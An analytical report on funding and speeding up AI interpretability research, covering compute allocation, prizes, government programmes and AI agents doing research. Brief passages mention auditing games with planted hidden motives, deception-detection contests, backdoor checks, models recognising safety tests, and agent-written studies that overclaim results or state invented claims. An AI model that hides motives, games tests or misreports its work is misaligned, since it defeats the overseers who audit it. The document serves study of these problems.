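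The team still produced useful interpretability research. Its sparse autoencoder for GPT-4, with 16 million features, was one of the largest of its time, and OpenAI published the work in June 2024, after both of the team's leaders had left. A voluntary promise can therefore support real research while it lasts, but a change of priorities can end it within days.

Several researchers propose ways to make such promises checkable. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. The auditors would have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims, and that the company has no other chips. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research,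 according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

Auditors would also need a definition of safety research that companies could not stretch. A team might use interpretability to find out why a model fails at programming and report the work as safety. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than let capability work pass as something else. This makes cheating harder, though it could discourage companies from interpretability projects that serve both safety and capabilities. Reporting interpretability separately would at least let people see whether the total going to it was rising.

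### Would it pay a company to do more?

Amodei hopes that competition will give companies part of the motive to invest in interpretability. Anthropic intends to sell it to customers who highly value explanations, and he tells competitors who dislike this that they should invest more too. If banks would pay extra for a model that can justify its decisions, companies would have a reason to improve their methods even if they weren't worried about catastrophe.

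But the commercial product and the safety tool may not need the same research. A bank that wants a reason for each mortgage decision may settle for one that satisfies its customers and regulators, while a safety team wants to find motives that nobody has thought to ask about. Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was convincing but wrong, and a customer could not have known it was wrong without access to the model's activations. Competition would reward accurate explanations only if buyers could test them. A company that sees its methods as a unique advantage also has less reason to publish them, which would slow down everyone else.

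The other side of the account is what the compute could have earned elsewhere. Every chip that traces circuits is unavailable for customers or for training the next model. But a company starting from a low share would give up surprisingly little. Suppose that Anthropic doubled safety's share of research compute from 6% to 12%. The share left for everything else would fall from 94% to 88%. If the total grows fourfold each year, growth makes up the loss in

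ln(94 ÷ 88) ÷ ln 4 ≈ 0.048 years

or about 17 days. In other words, capability research would have the compute that it would otherwise have had 17 days earlier. This treats growth in spending as growth in compute and ignores staff, and moving the company's best researchers could cost it more than moving the chips.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a far larger shift, mainly to slow AI development. In its illustration, capability research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, while other research, such as safety, rises from 4% to 11%. Most of the freed compute goes to serving customers, which rises from 19% to 51% of the total, so the company could earn money from those chips. The illustration also suggests that safety research could nearly triple its compute with only about a sixth of what capability research gave up.

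Employees can press for such changes because they know more than outsiders. Anthropic shares the unredacted roadmap with its board and all its full-time staff, so employees can tell when the company drops an unpublished goal. But management decides whether anything changes. When Leike resigned, he told the public that his team had been short of compute, but this did not get the team more.

Investors could push AI companies to spend more or less on interpretability. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic has filed its S-1, the US form for registering shares before a public offering. Public shareholders may object to spending that brings in no revenue. They may also want protection against a costly accident, or value interpretability as a product. There is little evidence so far about which concern will prevail.

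### Is the field short of compute or of ideas?

Moving compute helps only as far as a lack of compute is what holds researchers back. The model in the previous section can be extended to include compute, *C*:

progress = constant × *N*^λ × *C*^μ

The exponent μ (mu) measures how much extra compute helps when the number of researchers stays the same. If μ is 0.25, doubling the compute speeds up progress by only 19%, and going 2.5 times faster takes 39 times as much compute. Nobody has measured μ for interpretability, but the research so far gives some clues.

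Several results suggest compute matters a good deal. Larger sparse autoencoders recover concepts that smaller ones miss, and Anthropic's researchers find it infeasible to run their natural language autoencoder throughout a large training run. More chips could also shorten some of the pre-release work on a new model, because researchers can test many features or prompts at once.

The argument that ideas are scarcer than compute rests mostly on the results companies got from the compute they used. Google DeepMind filled 20 pebibytes of disk for its autoencoders, and its researchers then found that the features often did poorly on practical tasks. Ten times as many chips would probably have produced ten times as many features with the same weakness. By contrast, the steering experiment that revealed hidden misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 got its best result from a single pair of prompts.

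Whether a shortage of staff or of compute slows the work more seems to depend on its stage. Researchers looking for a better method mostly need time, good judgement and access to the right model, so a company would help them more by assigning engineers and sharing its checkpoints than by doubling their chips. Once a method has found planted flaws in blind tests, compute limits the work more, because the company then wants to apply the method to every new model and to live conversations. The natural language autoencoder may be approaching that point, though it still fails in most attempts at the hardest auditing game.

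A company could reserve compute for interpretability now and release it when a method passes a test. This would avoid spending $150 million on tools that explain little, and a team with a working tool wouldn't have to ask for chips during a product launch. The company would have to set the test and the amount of compute in advance, and let somebody outside the company check both.

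## What can governments, foundations and investors pay for?

Outside funders can pay researchers to try something, through grants, fellowships, compute credits and shared facilities. They can also promise money for a method that passes a test, through prizes, advance market commitments and preferences in government purchasing. Funders of interpretability have so far mostly paid for effort rather than results, probably because researchers don't yet agree on how to measure a result.

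| Way of paying | When the money arrives | What the funder must be able to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Grant or fellowship | Before the work | Whether the people and the plan are good |
| Compute credits | Before the work | Whether a lack of chips is holding the team back |
| Shared facility | Before the work | Whether enough researchers will use it |
| Prize | After a success | Whether a method has passed a fair test |
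| Advance market commitment | With each sale | Whether a product meets a standard set years earlier |
| Purchasing preference | When an agency buys an AI system | Whether one system is more interpretable than another |

### What a prize would have to measure

Grants suit the search for new methods, because nobody can specify the result in advance. But a team can spend a grant improving a score that turns out not to matter, as happened with sparse autoencoders. With a prize, the funder pays only if a team succeeds, so the researchers bear the risk. A team that expects to spend $1 million and gives itself a 10% chance of winning needs a prize of at least $10 million to break even on average, and it has to pay its staff before any prize is awarded. Prizes therefore favour companies with capital over university groups, unless the funder also covers some of the costs.

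Auditing games could supply the test, but they would need many models. Suppose each model has one flaw, and the prize goes to any team that finds at least 80% of the flaws. A mediocre method that finds each flaw half the time would pass a test on ten models 5.5% of the time. If 20 teams entered with such methods, the chance that at least one of them won would be about two in three. With a test on 20 models, that chance would fall to about 11%.

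The organisers would also have to include models without flaws, because a team could otherwise win by accusing every model. A simple score is

score = share of flawed models caught − share of sound models accused

A team that flags everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, while one that catches 80% of the planted flaws with a 10% false positive rate scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Even a good score would show only that the method finds the kinds of flaw that people know how to plant.

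In an advance market commitment, buyers promise to purchase a product at a set price if anyone makes it. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion this way for pneumococcal vaccines. A government might similarly promise to buy 200 interpretability audits of AI models at $100,000 each, if the auditor's method had passed a blind test. If each audit cost the auditor $40,000, the auditor would earn $12 million towards the cost of inventing the method. The government would pay nothing if nobody succeeded. It is difficult to write a standard that will still make sense when the method arrives, because the models will have changed by then.

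### The FAS plan for the United States

*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy think tank, recommends that the US government make interpretability a "strategic priority" in its plan for AI research, which guides federal spending over three to five years. The label would not bring any money by itself. The White House budget office would have to tell agencies to follow the plan, the agencies would have to ask for funds, and Congress would have to approve them before agencies could offer grants, prizes or tax credits. This could easily take more than a year because it depends on the annual federal budget.

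FAS also wants federal agencies to sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability organisations. The agencies would attack AI systems intended for high-stakes work to find weaknesses, and the researchers would try to trace the causes and fix the weaknesses. This looks like the easiest of the memo's proposals to start, because the agencies know about security threats that companies don't, and repeating an attack would show whether a fix had worked.

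The memo's remaining proposal is that agencies should prefer interpretable systems when they buy AI. They would treat a lack of understanding as part of the cost. Suppose that an opaque system costs $10 million and has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that would do $20 million of damage. Its full cost is

$10 million + 0.10 × $20 million = $12 million

A more interpretable system costs $11 million, but its makers can find more of the faults, which reduces the chance of failure to 4%. Its full cost is $11.8 million, so the agency should buy it. If the chance were 6%, the full cost would be $12.2 million and the agency should buy the opaque system. A difference of two percentage points changes which system the agency should buy, and nobody can currently measure that difference.

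The preference requires a ranking of systems by interpretability, which FAS acknowledges is "currently challenging" to define. FAS also says that standard metrics may be premature, but it hopes that research under its other proposals will make a ranking possible. Until then, the preference could do harm, because a seller might win contracts with explanations that sound good but are wrong, like Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59.

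Once a measure exists, the government could apply such a preference when buying AI. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreed to help the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, evaluate AI during procurement.

### Experiments on a model that stays on its owner's computers

Prizes and grants are of limited use to researchers who cannot access the internals of the models they want to study. Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, raised this problem with the US government in March 2025, while it was preparing its AI Action Plan. They call for *computational transparency*, the ability of outsiders to inspect and change the calculations inside a model. Customers of a closed model see only its inputs and outputs. Publishing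 the weights solves this but lets anyone copy the model. Bau and colleagues propose that the owner keep the weights and researchers run their experiments on the model where it is hosted.

They argued that the United States was losing the research to China because of American secrecy. Researchers studying reasoning models had come to focus on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with published weights, because OpenAI didn't give outsiders access to the internals of its own. They asked for long-term funding for interpretability research, dedicated public computing power and a NIST working group to set technical standards for access.

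Their example is an existing public research service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which David Bau directs at Northeastern University. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of American university science, gave it a $9 million grant. Bau therefore had a direct interest in the recommendation, and his co-author Tom McGrath co-founded Goodfire, but their description of the access problem is accurate.

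To use it, a researcher writes a short program with a free software library called NNsight. For the Dallas example, the program might give the model the text "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", replace the Texas pattern at layer 40 with the California pattern, and save the probabilities of the next word. The library sends the program to NDIF's computers, which already have the model loaded. They run the program and return only the saved probabilities. NDIF's *The Fabric* explains that many people can share one loaded model, since a single request may take a fraction of a second. Use is free for researchers and teachers who have a US affiliation or collaborator.

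Sharing saves a lot of money on large models. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its weights fill 810 gigabytes, which in practice takes a machine with eight high-end chips. At $3 per chip per hour, keeping it running costs about $210,000 a year. A group that needed it for only 100 hours could rent the chips for $2,400, but would also need someone who knew how to run the model across them.

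Keeping a model's weights on the owner's computers does not fully protect them from theft. Much of the model's work consists of multiplying activations by tables of weights. Someone who can set the activations freely could enter 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else, and the output would be the first column of the table. Repeating this for every position would reveal the whole table. Bau and colleagues therefore want providers to monitor use and limit how much anyone can download. A model with 100 billion weights of two bytes each fills 200 gigabytes, so a limit of one gigabyte a day per person would give the owner 200 days to detect someone copying it, or 20 days to detect ten people working together.

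Nobody has yet shown that this is enough to persuade a leading company. The language models that NDIF advertises all have published weights, which don't need protecting. One of them is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. By releasing this smaller model, OpenAI has partly answered the complaint about DeepSeek, but it has not opened its best models. For now, NDIF mainly saves academics the cost of hardware.

### What the US government did next

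The Action Plan of July 2025 included some of these ideas. It called for a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) with CAISI and NSF. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, welcomed the programme and the plan's promise to include interpretability in the coming federal research strategy. Breaking Defense reports that the plan also proposed hackathons in which agencies would invite outside experts to test AI systems.

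The plan included no cost estimates for any of this. The American Enterprise Institute's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) argued that the DARPA item lacked the urgency and scale the problem demanded, and that the plan as a whole had no timetable and no clear sign of new money.

Nearly a year passed before the resulting programme, AI Forge, invited universities to register their interest. DARPA first held a workshop in January 2026 with eight AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), published in June, set out 15 research challenges and argued that companies neglect them because the work has no immediate commercial payoff. In NSF's version of the announcement, programme manager Matthew Marge adds that the work needs both companies' computing power and universities' deeper, longer research, and that neither group can easily supply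 both.

DARPA lists five of the challenges under interpretability, but only three clearly involve a model's internals: finding the mechanisms that cause a decision, automating explanations and tracing how AI agents make plans. Another is about explaining failures *without* access to the internals, and the fifth is about checking the results of AI systems that do science. So DARPA can count a project as interpretability even if it doesn't study a model's internal computation.

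According to *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, projects in the first round could have a total budget of up to $1.5 million, including overheads, and teams could ask for cloud computing on top. Projects last 12 months, and teams should publish their work under licences that let others reuse it. Each university could submit only one proposal, though its researchers could also join other universities' bids. This limit spreads the opportunity widely, but it meant that Northeastern and MIT, which each have several researchers who could lead a project, could each put forward only one of them as leader.

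In August 2026 the website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. DARPA had expected to make several awards, ranging from $750,000 to $3 million or more. Ten projects at the first round's limit of $1.5 million would cost $15 million. If a third of that, $5 million, went to interpretability, it would pay for 25 researchers for a year at $200,000 each, including overheads. That would be a useful addition to a field with perhaps 120 full-time people outside universities and Google DeepMind, though some of the 25 would be academics who already work on interpretability.

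AI Forge is tiny compared with what some people have asked for. In *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?* (2023), Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, told Congress that interpretability deserved an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project. That project cost about $2.7 billion, enough to pay for 1,800 AI Forge projects at the first-round limit. Watney admitted that the analogy was imperfect. The genome project had a fixed text of about three billion letters to read and a clear end, whereas AI companies keep replacing the models that an interpretability project would map. His stronger argument for public money is that companies gain more from finding commercial uses for a model than from a general understanding of it, although the public would benefit from both.

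AI Forge has since revised its challenges for a second round. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine. Two of these, predicting failures and establishing their causes, concern interpretability. Checking scientific results has moved to a new category. The narrower list is an improvement because either interpretability challenge could lead to a blind test. But a 12-month project that starts in early 2027 will finish in early 2028. That is too late if very powerful AI arrives in December 2027, and it leaves little time to build on the results even if it arrives in 2029.

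CAISI has become CAISSI. The tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* don't mention interpretability, but one is to check foreign systems for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret cue triggers. Testers who study only a model's outputs have to guess the cue, so the centre has a practical reason to pay for methods that examine the model's internals.

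DARPA is also paying for an alternative called CLARA, a programme that aims to combine machine learning with automated logical reasoning so that people can check how a system reached its answer (Daigle 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*). This is closer to what Bengio recommends than to explaining the models that companies sell today.

### Public money in Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute moved faster, launching the £15 million Alignment Project in July 2025 with other funders including Canada's AI safety institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. By February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, and the fund had grown to £27 million and awarded grants to 60 projects in its first round. Interpretability probably gets a modest share, because the fund also supports many other subjects, such as game theory and learning theory.

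Watney recommended this kind of joint fund to Congress in 2023. He gave the example of a $1 million OpenAI grant programme for cybersecurity, which was far too small to influence research. A joint fund lets a government add the companies' money and technical knowledge to its own. It also involves companies in research that may produce unwelcome findings about their models, so the public partner should have the final say on what the fund supports.

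### What does private money add?

A funder's impact is only the difference between what happens with its money and what would have happened without it. This difference is hard to observe, but it probably varies a good deal between the main private sources of funding.

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, supports academics and non-profits through a competition about deception. Its *AI Interpretability* describes red teams competing against blue teams, which have to detect deceptive reasoning or communication without knowing in advance what they are looking for. It doesn't give the size of the awards. The competition resembles a prize but is partly a way to fund research, and its outputs will include papers. Anthropic already runs such tests on its own models, but a company has an interest in how its own audits turn out. An independent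 contest could therefore produce evidence that nobody else would, and a scoring method for later prizes.

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is one of the largest funders of AI safety. In early 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. It listed 21 research areas, several of them in interpretability, including detecting deception from activations and building better benchmarks. Its grants can support work that has no obvious customer. But when one foundation provides so much of the money, a change in its views can redirect many groups at once, and a researcher whose ideas it rejects may have nowhere else to apply.

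Credits from AI companies are smaller. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service, for research on open-weight models. Interpretability isn't among the listed research directions, though the company welcomes other ideas. One listed question is why training a model on a narrow harmful task can make it misbehave much more widely, and which mechanisms are responsible. The credits seem best suited to training models with planted flaws, which auditing games need in large numbers. They also bring the company users and cost it less than their face value, so they are partly marketing, though that may not matter to a student who needs to train 20 flawed models.

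Investors provide by far the largest sum. Goodfire raised $150 million in February 2026, in a round led by the investment firm B Capital. If each person costs $500,000 a year in salary, compute and offices, that would support 100 people for three years, compared with the roughly 30 who worked there in September 2025. SVDaily reports that Goodfire will use the money to study how models work, develop new interpretability methods, build a platform for designing AI models, and expand its work with partners in AI agents and life sciences.

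Nearly all of this money is probably new to the field, since investors looking for a profit would otherwise have bought shares in some other company. Fewer of the people are new to it, because Goodfire's staff include researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and leading universities, some of whom would have studied interpretability anyway. Investors will also expect the company to work on what customers will pay for, which may not be what a safety researcher would choose. An extra $1 million from a foundation would increase Goodfire's round by less than 1%, but the same amount could fund a small university group for several years.

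### Shared tools and open models

Funding tools that many researchers can share is one of the cheapest ways to help. Neuronpedia, a free website, lets people look up a feature, read the texts that activate it, and turn it up or down to see how the model's answers change. It hosts Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope autoencoders, so a student can study features without paying to train autoencoders or storing thousands of terabytes of activations. Commercial investors have little reason to fund a free website, and academics get more credit for a new paper than for keeping an old tool running. A small grant may therefore add more here than in a popular research area.

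Mistakes in a shared tool also spread to its users. If an AI model gives a feature a misleading label, hundreds of people may rely on that label. Funders could reduce this risk by paying for the dull work of checking labels on new texts and on random networks.

All of this depends on companies releasing model weights, which costs funders nothing but is up to the companies. These releases have made much of the field's research possible. But safety researchers worry mainly about frontier models, so they need to know how much of what they learn from open models will apply to frontier ones.

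Specific findings hardly transfer from open models to frontier ones. The numbers that represent Texas in a Llama model don't represent it in Claude, because each network learns its own way of encoding concepts during training. Rates don't transfer reliably either. If an open model recognises 5% of safety tests as tests, a more capable model may recognise many more. Some problems, such as long reasoning that a model never writes down, might not appear in open models until a year or two after they matter in frontier ones.

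Methods transfer better. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders on small networks before Anthropic applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, and many groups had used steering on open models before Anthropic suppressed test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Negative results can be useful too. If a score does not distinguish a trained open model from one with random weights, a company should run the same check on its own models before trusting that score. But a method that runs on a larger model may not find as much there. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest language model NDIF advertises, dates from July 2024, so success on it is weak evidence about late-2026 models.

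Nobody seems to have measured how often interpretability methods developed on open models still work on frontier models, although it would be fairly easy. A funder could choose 20 methods that had worked on open models and pay a company's staff to test them on its newest model, using planted flaws. Outside researchers would not need to see the weights. If 15 of the methods still worked, grants for research on open models would look like excellent value. If only two did, the money would be better spent on access to frontier models.

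## Can AI systems do the research themselves?

Training a new researcher takes a year or more, but a company with enough chips can start hundreds of copies of an AI model within minutes. If those copies could do interpretability research, the field could grow much faster than by hiring. AI systems already do some of the work. The table divides a project into five steps, using the Dallas example, in which researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku works out "Texas" before it answers "Austin".

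| Step | In the Dallas example | What AI systems can do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Does the model identify the state first? | Suggest sensible directions, but drop them too easily |
| Gather activations | Record which features respond to the sentence | Write and run the code |
| Propose an explanation | These features stand for Texas | Label huge numbers of features, with many mistakes |
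| Test it by intervention | Replace Texas with California | Run the experiment, but often misread the result |
| Judge the result | Is the evidence good enough to rely on? | Find faults, but seldom fix a bad design |

### Labelling neurons automatically

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the labelling step in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), using GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) explains the procedure. The OpenAI researchers ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and recorded how strongly each neuron responded to each token. They showed GPT-4 the 20 texts that activated a neuron most and asked for a short description. Another copy of GPT-4 used only this description to predict the neuron's response to each token of a text. The closer the predictions were to the real responses,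 the higher the description scored.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron responds to the names of cities:

| | Maria | flew | from | Oslo | to | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual response | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Predicted from "cities" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Predicted from "proper names" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The score is the correlation between the actual and predicted responses:

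score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) ÷ √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

where aᵢ is the actual response to word *i*, pᵢ is the predicted response, and ā and p̄ are their averages. A perfect match scores 1. "Cities" scores 0.99, and the vaguer "proper names" still gets 0.70. Without "Maria" in the sentence, the two descriptions would score the same. A description that is too broad can therefore do well if the test text contains nothing to expose it.

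Most of GPT-4's descriptions scored badly. OpenAI reports that over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were not very interesting. Larger models wrote better descriptions, but the improvement was slow and GPT-4 still did worse than people. Scores also fell sharply when larger networks were studied, which is discouraging because people want to use the method on frontier models. A current model would presumably write better descriptions than GPT-4, but the test would have the same weaknesses.

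The researchers got much better scores when they searched for easily explained directions in the space of activations instead of explaining single neurons. Their procedure started with a random direction, described it, adjusted the direction to fit the description better, and repeated these steps. In one layer, the average score was 0.147 for single neurons and 0.718 for directions found this way. GPT-4 could evidently describe some directions well, but a search for directions that are easy to describe may miss the ones that matter most to the model's behaviour.

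A high score also shows only a correlation. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. It might prepare the model to write a capital letter next, or it might count sentences, and "responds to full stops" would be correct either way. A stricter test replaces the neuron's real responses with the predicted ones and measures how much the model's output changes:

score = 1 − (change in output with the predicted responses ÷ change in output with the neuron held at its average)

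This takes far more compute, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

### Agents that run experiments

A model that labels neurons in this way has to work from the examples it receives, but an AI agent can also decide which experiment to run next. By 2024 researchers had built MAIA, an agent that studies image models. It can find the pictures that activate a neuron most, generate new ones and edit them. If a neuron responded to dogs on grass, for instance, MAIA could swap the grass for snow to see whether the neuron still responded. The researchers tested MAIA on artificial neurons whose meaning they had set. Atkinson and Feucht report that human judges slightly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of people who had used the same tools.

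*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) measured how well newer agents handle a small interpretability project. Each agent received a concept, such as the Portuguese language, and had to find the feature that best represented it among the 131,072 features of one of Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope autoencoders. The agent wrote its own test texts, checked which features responded, revised the texts and submitted one feature. The researchers then tested that feature on texts the agent had not seen, including traps such as English texts about Portuguese, and compared it with a feature experts had selected.

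| Measure | Best agent's score | Expert feature's score |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly the feature responds compared with others | 75 | 100 |
| How well it separates the concept from other texts | 93 | 99 |
| How far it can steer the model towards the concept | 31 | 58 |

The middle row comes from the formula

score = 100 × (2 × AUROC − 1)

where AUROC is the chance that a text about the concept activates the feature more than an unrelated or misleading text does. A score of 93 means that the agent's feature gets this right about 96.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the expert feature. So the agents nearly matched the experts at finding a feature that goes with the concept, but did about half as well at finding one that changes what the model writes. They often misread their own measurements and sometimes mistook the format of a text for its subject.

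The task was also easier than most real projects, because the researchers had already chosen the concept, the layer and the tool. Tan and colleagues didn't test the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, which would probably do better, since scores broadly rose with general ability among the models they tested. An agent that doesn't know what it is looking for has a much harder job. In the auditing game described earlier, the AI auditor usually failed to find the hidden motive, even with the natural language autoencoder.

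When agents write up complete interpretability studies, they often claim more than their experiments support. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) presents MechEvalAgent, a system that evaluates such studies by running their code as well as reading their conclusions. Agent-written studies failed some groups of consistency checks up to 27.3% of the time and failed a check on whether they justified their conclusions 23.3% of the time. One agent reported evaluating a circuit with a particular measure, but the code for that evaluation was missing. People make such mistakes too, and one human-written project contained a file that did not run.

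### Can agents handle an open question?

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research that no program can score. Two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 each worked on the main question of a different unpublished paper, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credits for chips. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers had spent months on the same questions, and they reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

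The agents proposed directions much like the researchers' own, so their ideas weren't the main problem. But they tested these ideas on small datasets they had assembled by hand or made up, and concluded that the ideas were wrong. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. They also asked other AI systems for dozens of reviews of their drafts. These reviewers found many of the faults that the researchers later raised, and never recommended acceptance. The agents needed to redesign the study in response, but they mostly added caveats.

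Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Stronger models have since appeared. Even so, these failures would matter a good deal in interpretability. For example, an agent could easily carry out the Dallas intervention, but it might abandon the idea after trying three badly chosen sentences.

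Other tests had similar results. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent improved on the existing method in one of 15 complete runs. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which 10 of 37 manuscripts by autonomous systems passed an automated review, but human reviewers then found invented or unsupported claims in some of those 10. It also cites evidence that agents explore a narrower range of questions than people do. That would be a serious drawback in a field where researchers still disagree about the basic unit. However, these tests mostly used older models.

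On tasks with a definite pass mark, the newest models do far better than older ones. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) gave ten agents 18 attempts each at scientific problems outside interpretability, such as designing a biosensor. Only 51 of the 180 attempts passed, but GPT-6 Astra passed 72% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67%, while a small model, Haiku 4.5, never passed. The successes cost very little compared with a researcher's salary. Astra's 18 attempts cost $190, or about $15 per success. GPT-5.6 Luna passed less than half as often as Astra, but each of its successes cost only about $1.40.

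Agents can also do safety research if the results can be scored clearly. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which several agents worked in parallel on how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A program scored the results, and the agents did better than people in a limited comparison. Interpretability projects would benefit in the same way only if somebody could turn them into problems with a score worth improving.

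### AI-led research at Anthropic

These tests are small. Anthropic, which uses agents every day, has begun to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. On Anthropic's scale, leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard way to make this measurement and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries its own risks.

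The headline figure doesn't show how much of Anthropic's interpretability research Claude leads, or whether research goes faster when Claude leads it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses speed. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The main result, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic's models have improved at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and METR thinks AI assistance probably accounts for most of it.

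The estimate is less certain than that interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times the old rate. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

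METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, such as benchmark problems, not whether Anthropic's interpretability team works faster. That team presumably has the same coding agents, and interpretability involves a lot of code, but employees told METR that AI had helped mostly as an assistant. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's understanding that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model.

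Employees who use Anthropic's best internal model think it speeds them up much more than the company's progress suggests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they rated themselves about 12 times as productive, on average, in informal polls and interviews. They may be overestimating, or they may be roughly right about the tasks that AI helps with while other tasks limit overall progress.

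### Working out the bottleneck

Suppose that an interpretability project takes ten months. Six of them go on work that AI can do ten times faster, such as writing code and labelling features, and four go on choosing the question and judging the evidence. With AI the six months shrink to 0.6, but the four stay as they are. The project takes 4.6 months and goes about 2.2 times faster. In general,

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share helped ÷ speed-up of that share + share not helped)

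which here gives 1 ÷ (0.6 ÷ 10 + 0.4) ≈ 2.2.

If AI can't speed up 40% of a project, the whole project can go at most 2.5 times faster, however fast AI does the rest. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Finding more steps that AI can do helps more than making it faster at the ones it already does. If AI could do 80% of the work ten times faster, the project would go 3.6 times faster. Anthropic has run into this kind of limit in its own work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now produces code so quickly that human review has become the constraint.

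The formula assumes that fast work can never replace slow work. In practice, a researcher who can test ten ideas in an afternoon doesn't need to spend a week choosing the best one. A July note from METR (2026) uses a formula that allows for this:

*U* = [β*g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1 ÷ (σ−1))

Here *U* is the overall speed-up, β is the share of time that researchers used to spend on the work AI speeds up, and *g* is how much faster AI makes that work. The number σ (sigma) measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. At σ = 0 they can't replace each other at all, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. At σ = 1 it becomes *g*^β. With β = 0.6 and *g* = 10, the results are:

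| σ | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 times |
| 0.5 | 2.9 times |
| 1 | 4.0 times |

The note gives the opinion of one METR researcher, Thomas Kwa, and others at METR disagree with it. METR's formula was written for coding, and nobody has measured σ for interpretability. It may currently be low, because producing a thousand more labels doesn't show which ones matter.

When a company's staff work faster, its progress doesn't speed up by the same amount, partly because experiments also need compute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that people would have to work about five times faster to double the pace of AI progress, and says another group's model implies about eight times.

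AI also speeds up capability work. If the tools that make interpretability 2.2 times faster also double the pace of capability work, which is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, the relative gain is only 2.2 ÷ 2 ≈ 1.1. The imaginary check from earlier needs eight years of work, for a system that will arrive in three. Without AI's help, the check would be five years late. With it, the check takes 3.7 years and the system arrives in 1.5, so the check is 2.2 years late. But capabilities advance as far in those 2.2 years as they would have in about 4.4 without AI's help, so the field has gained little.

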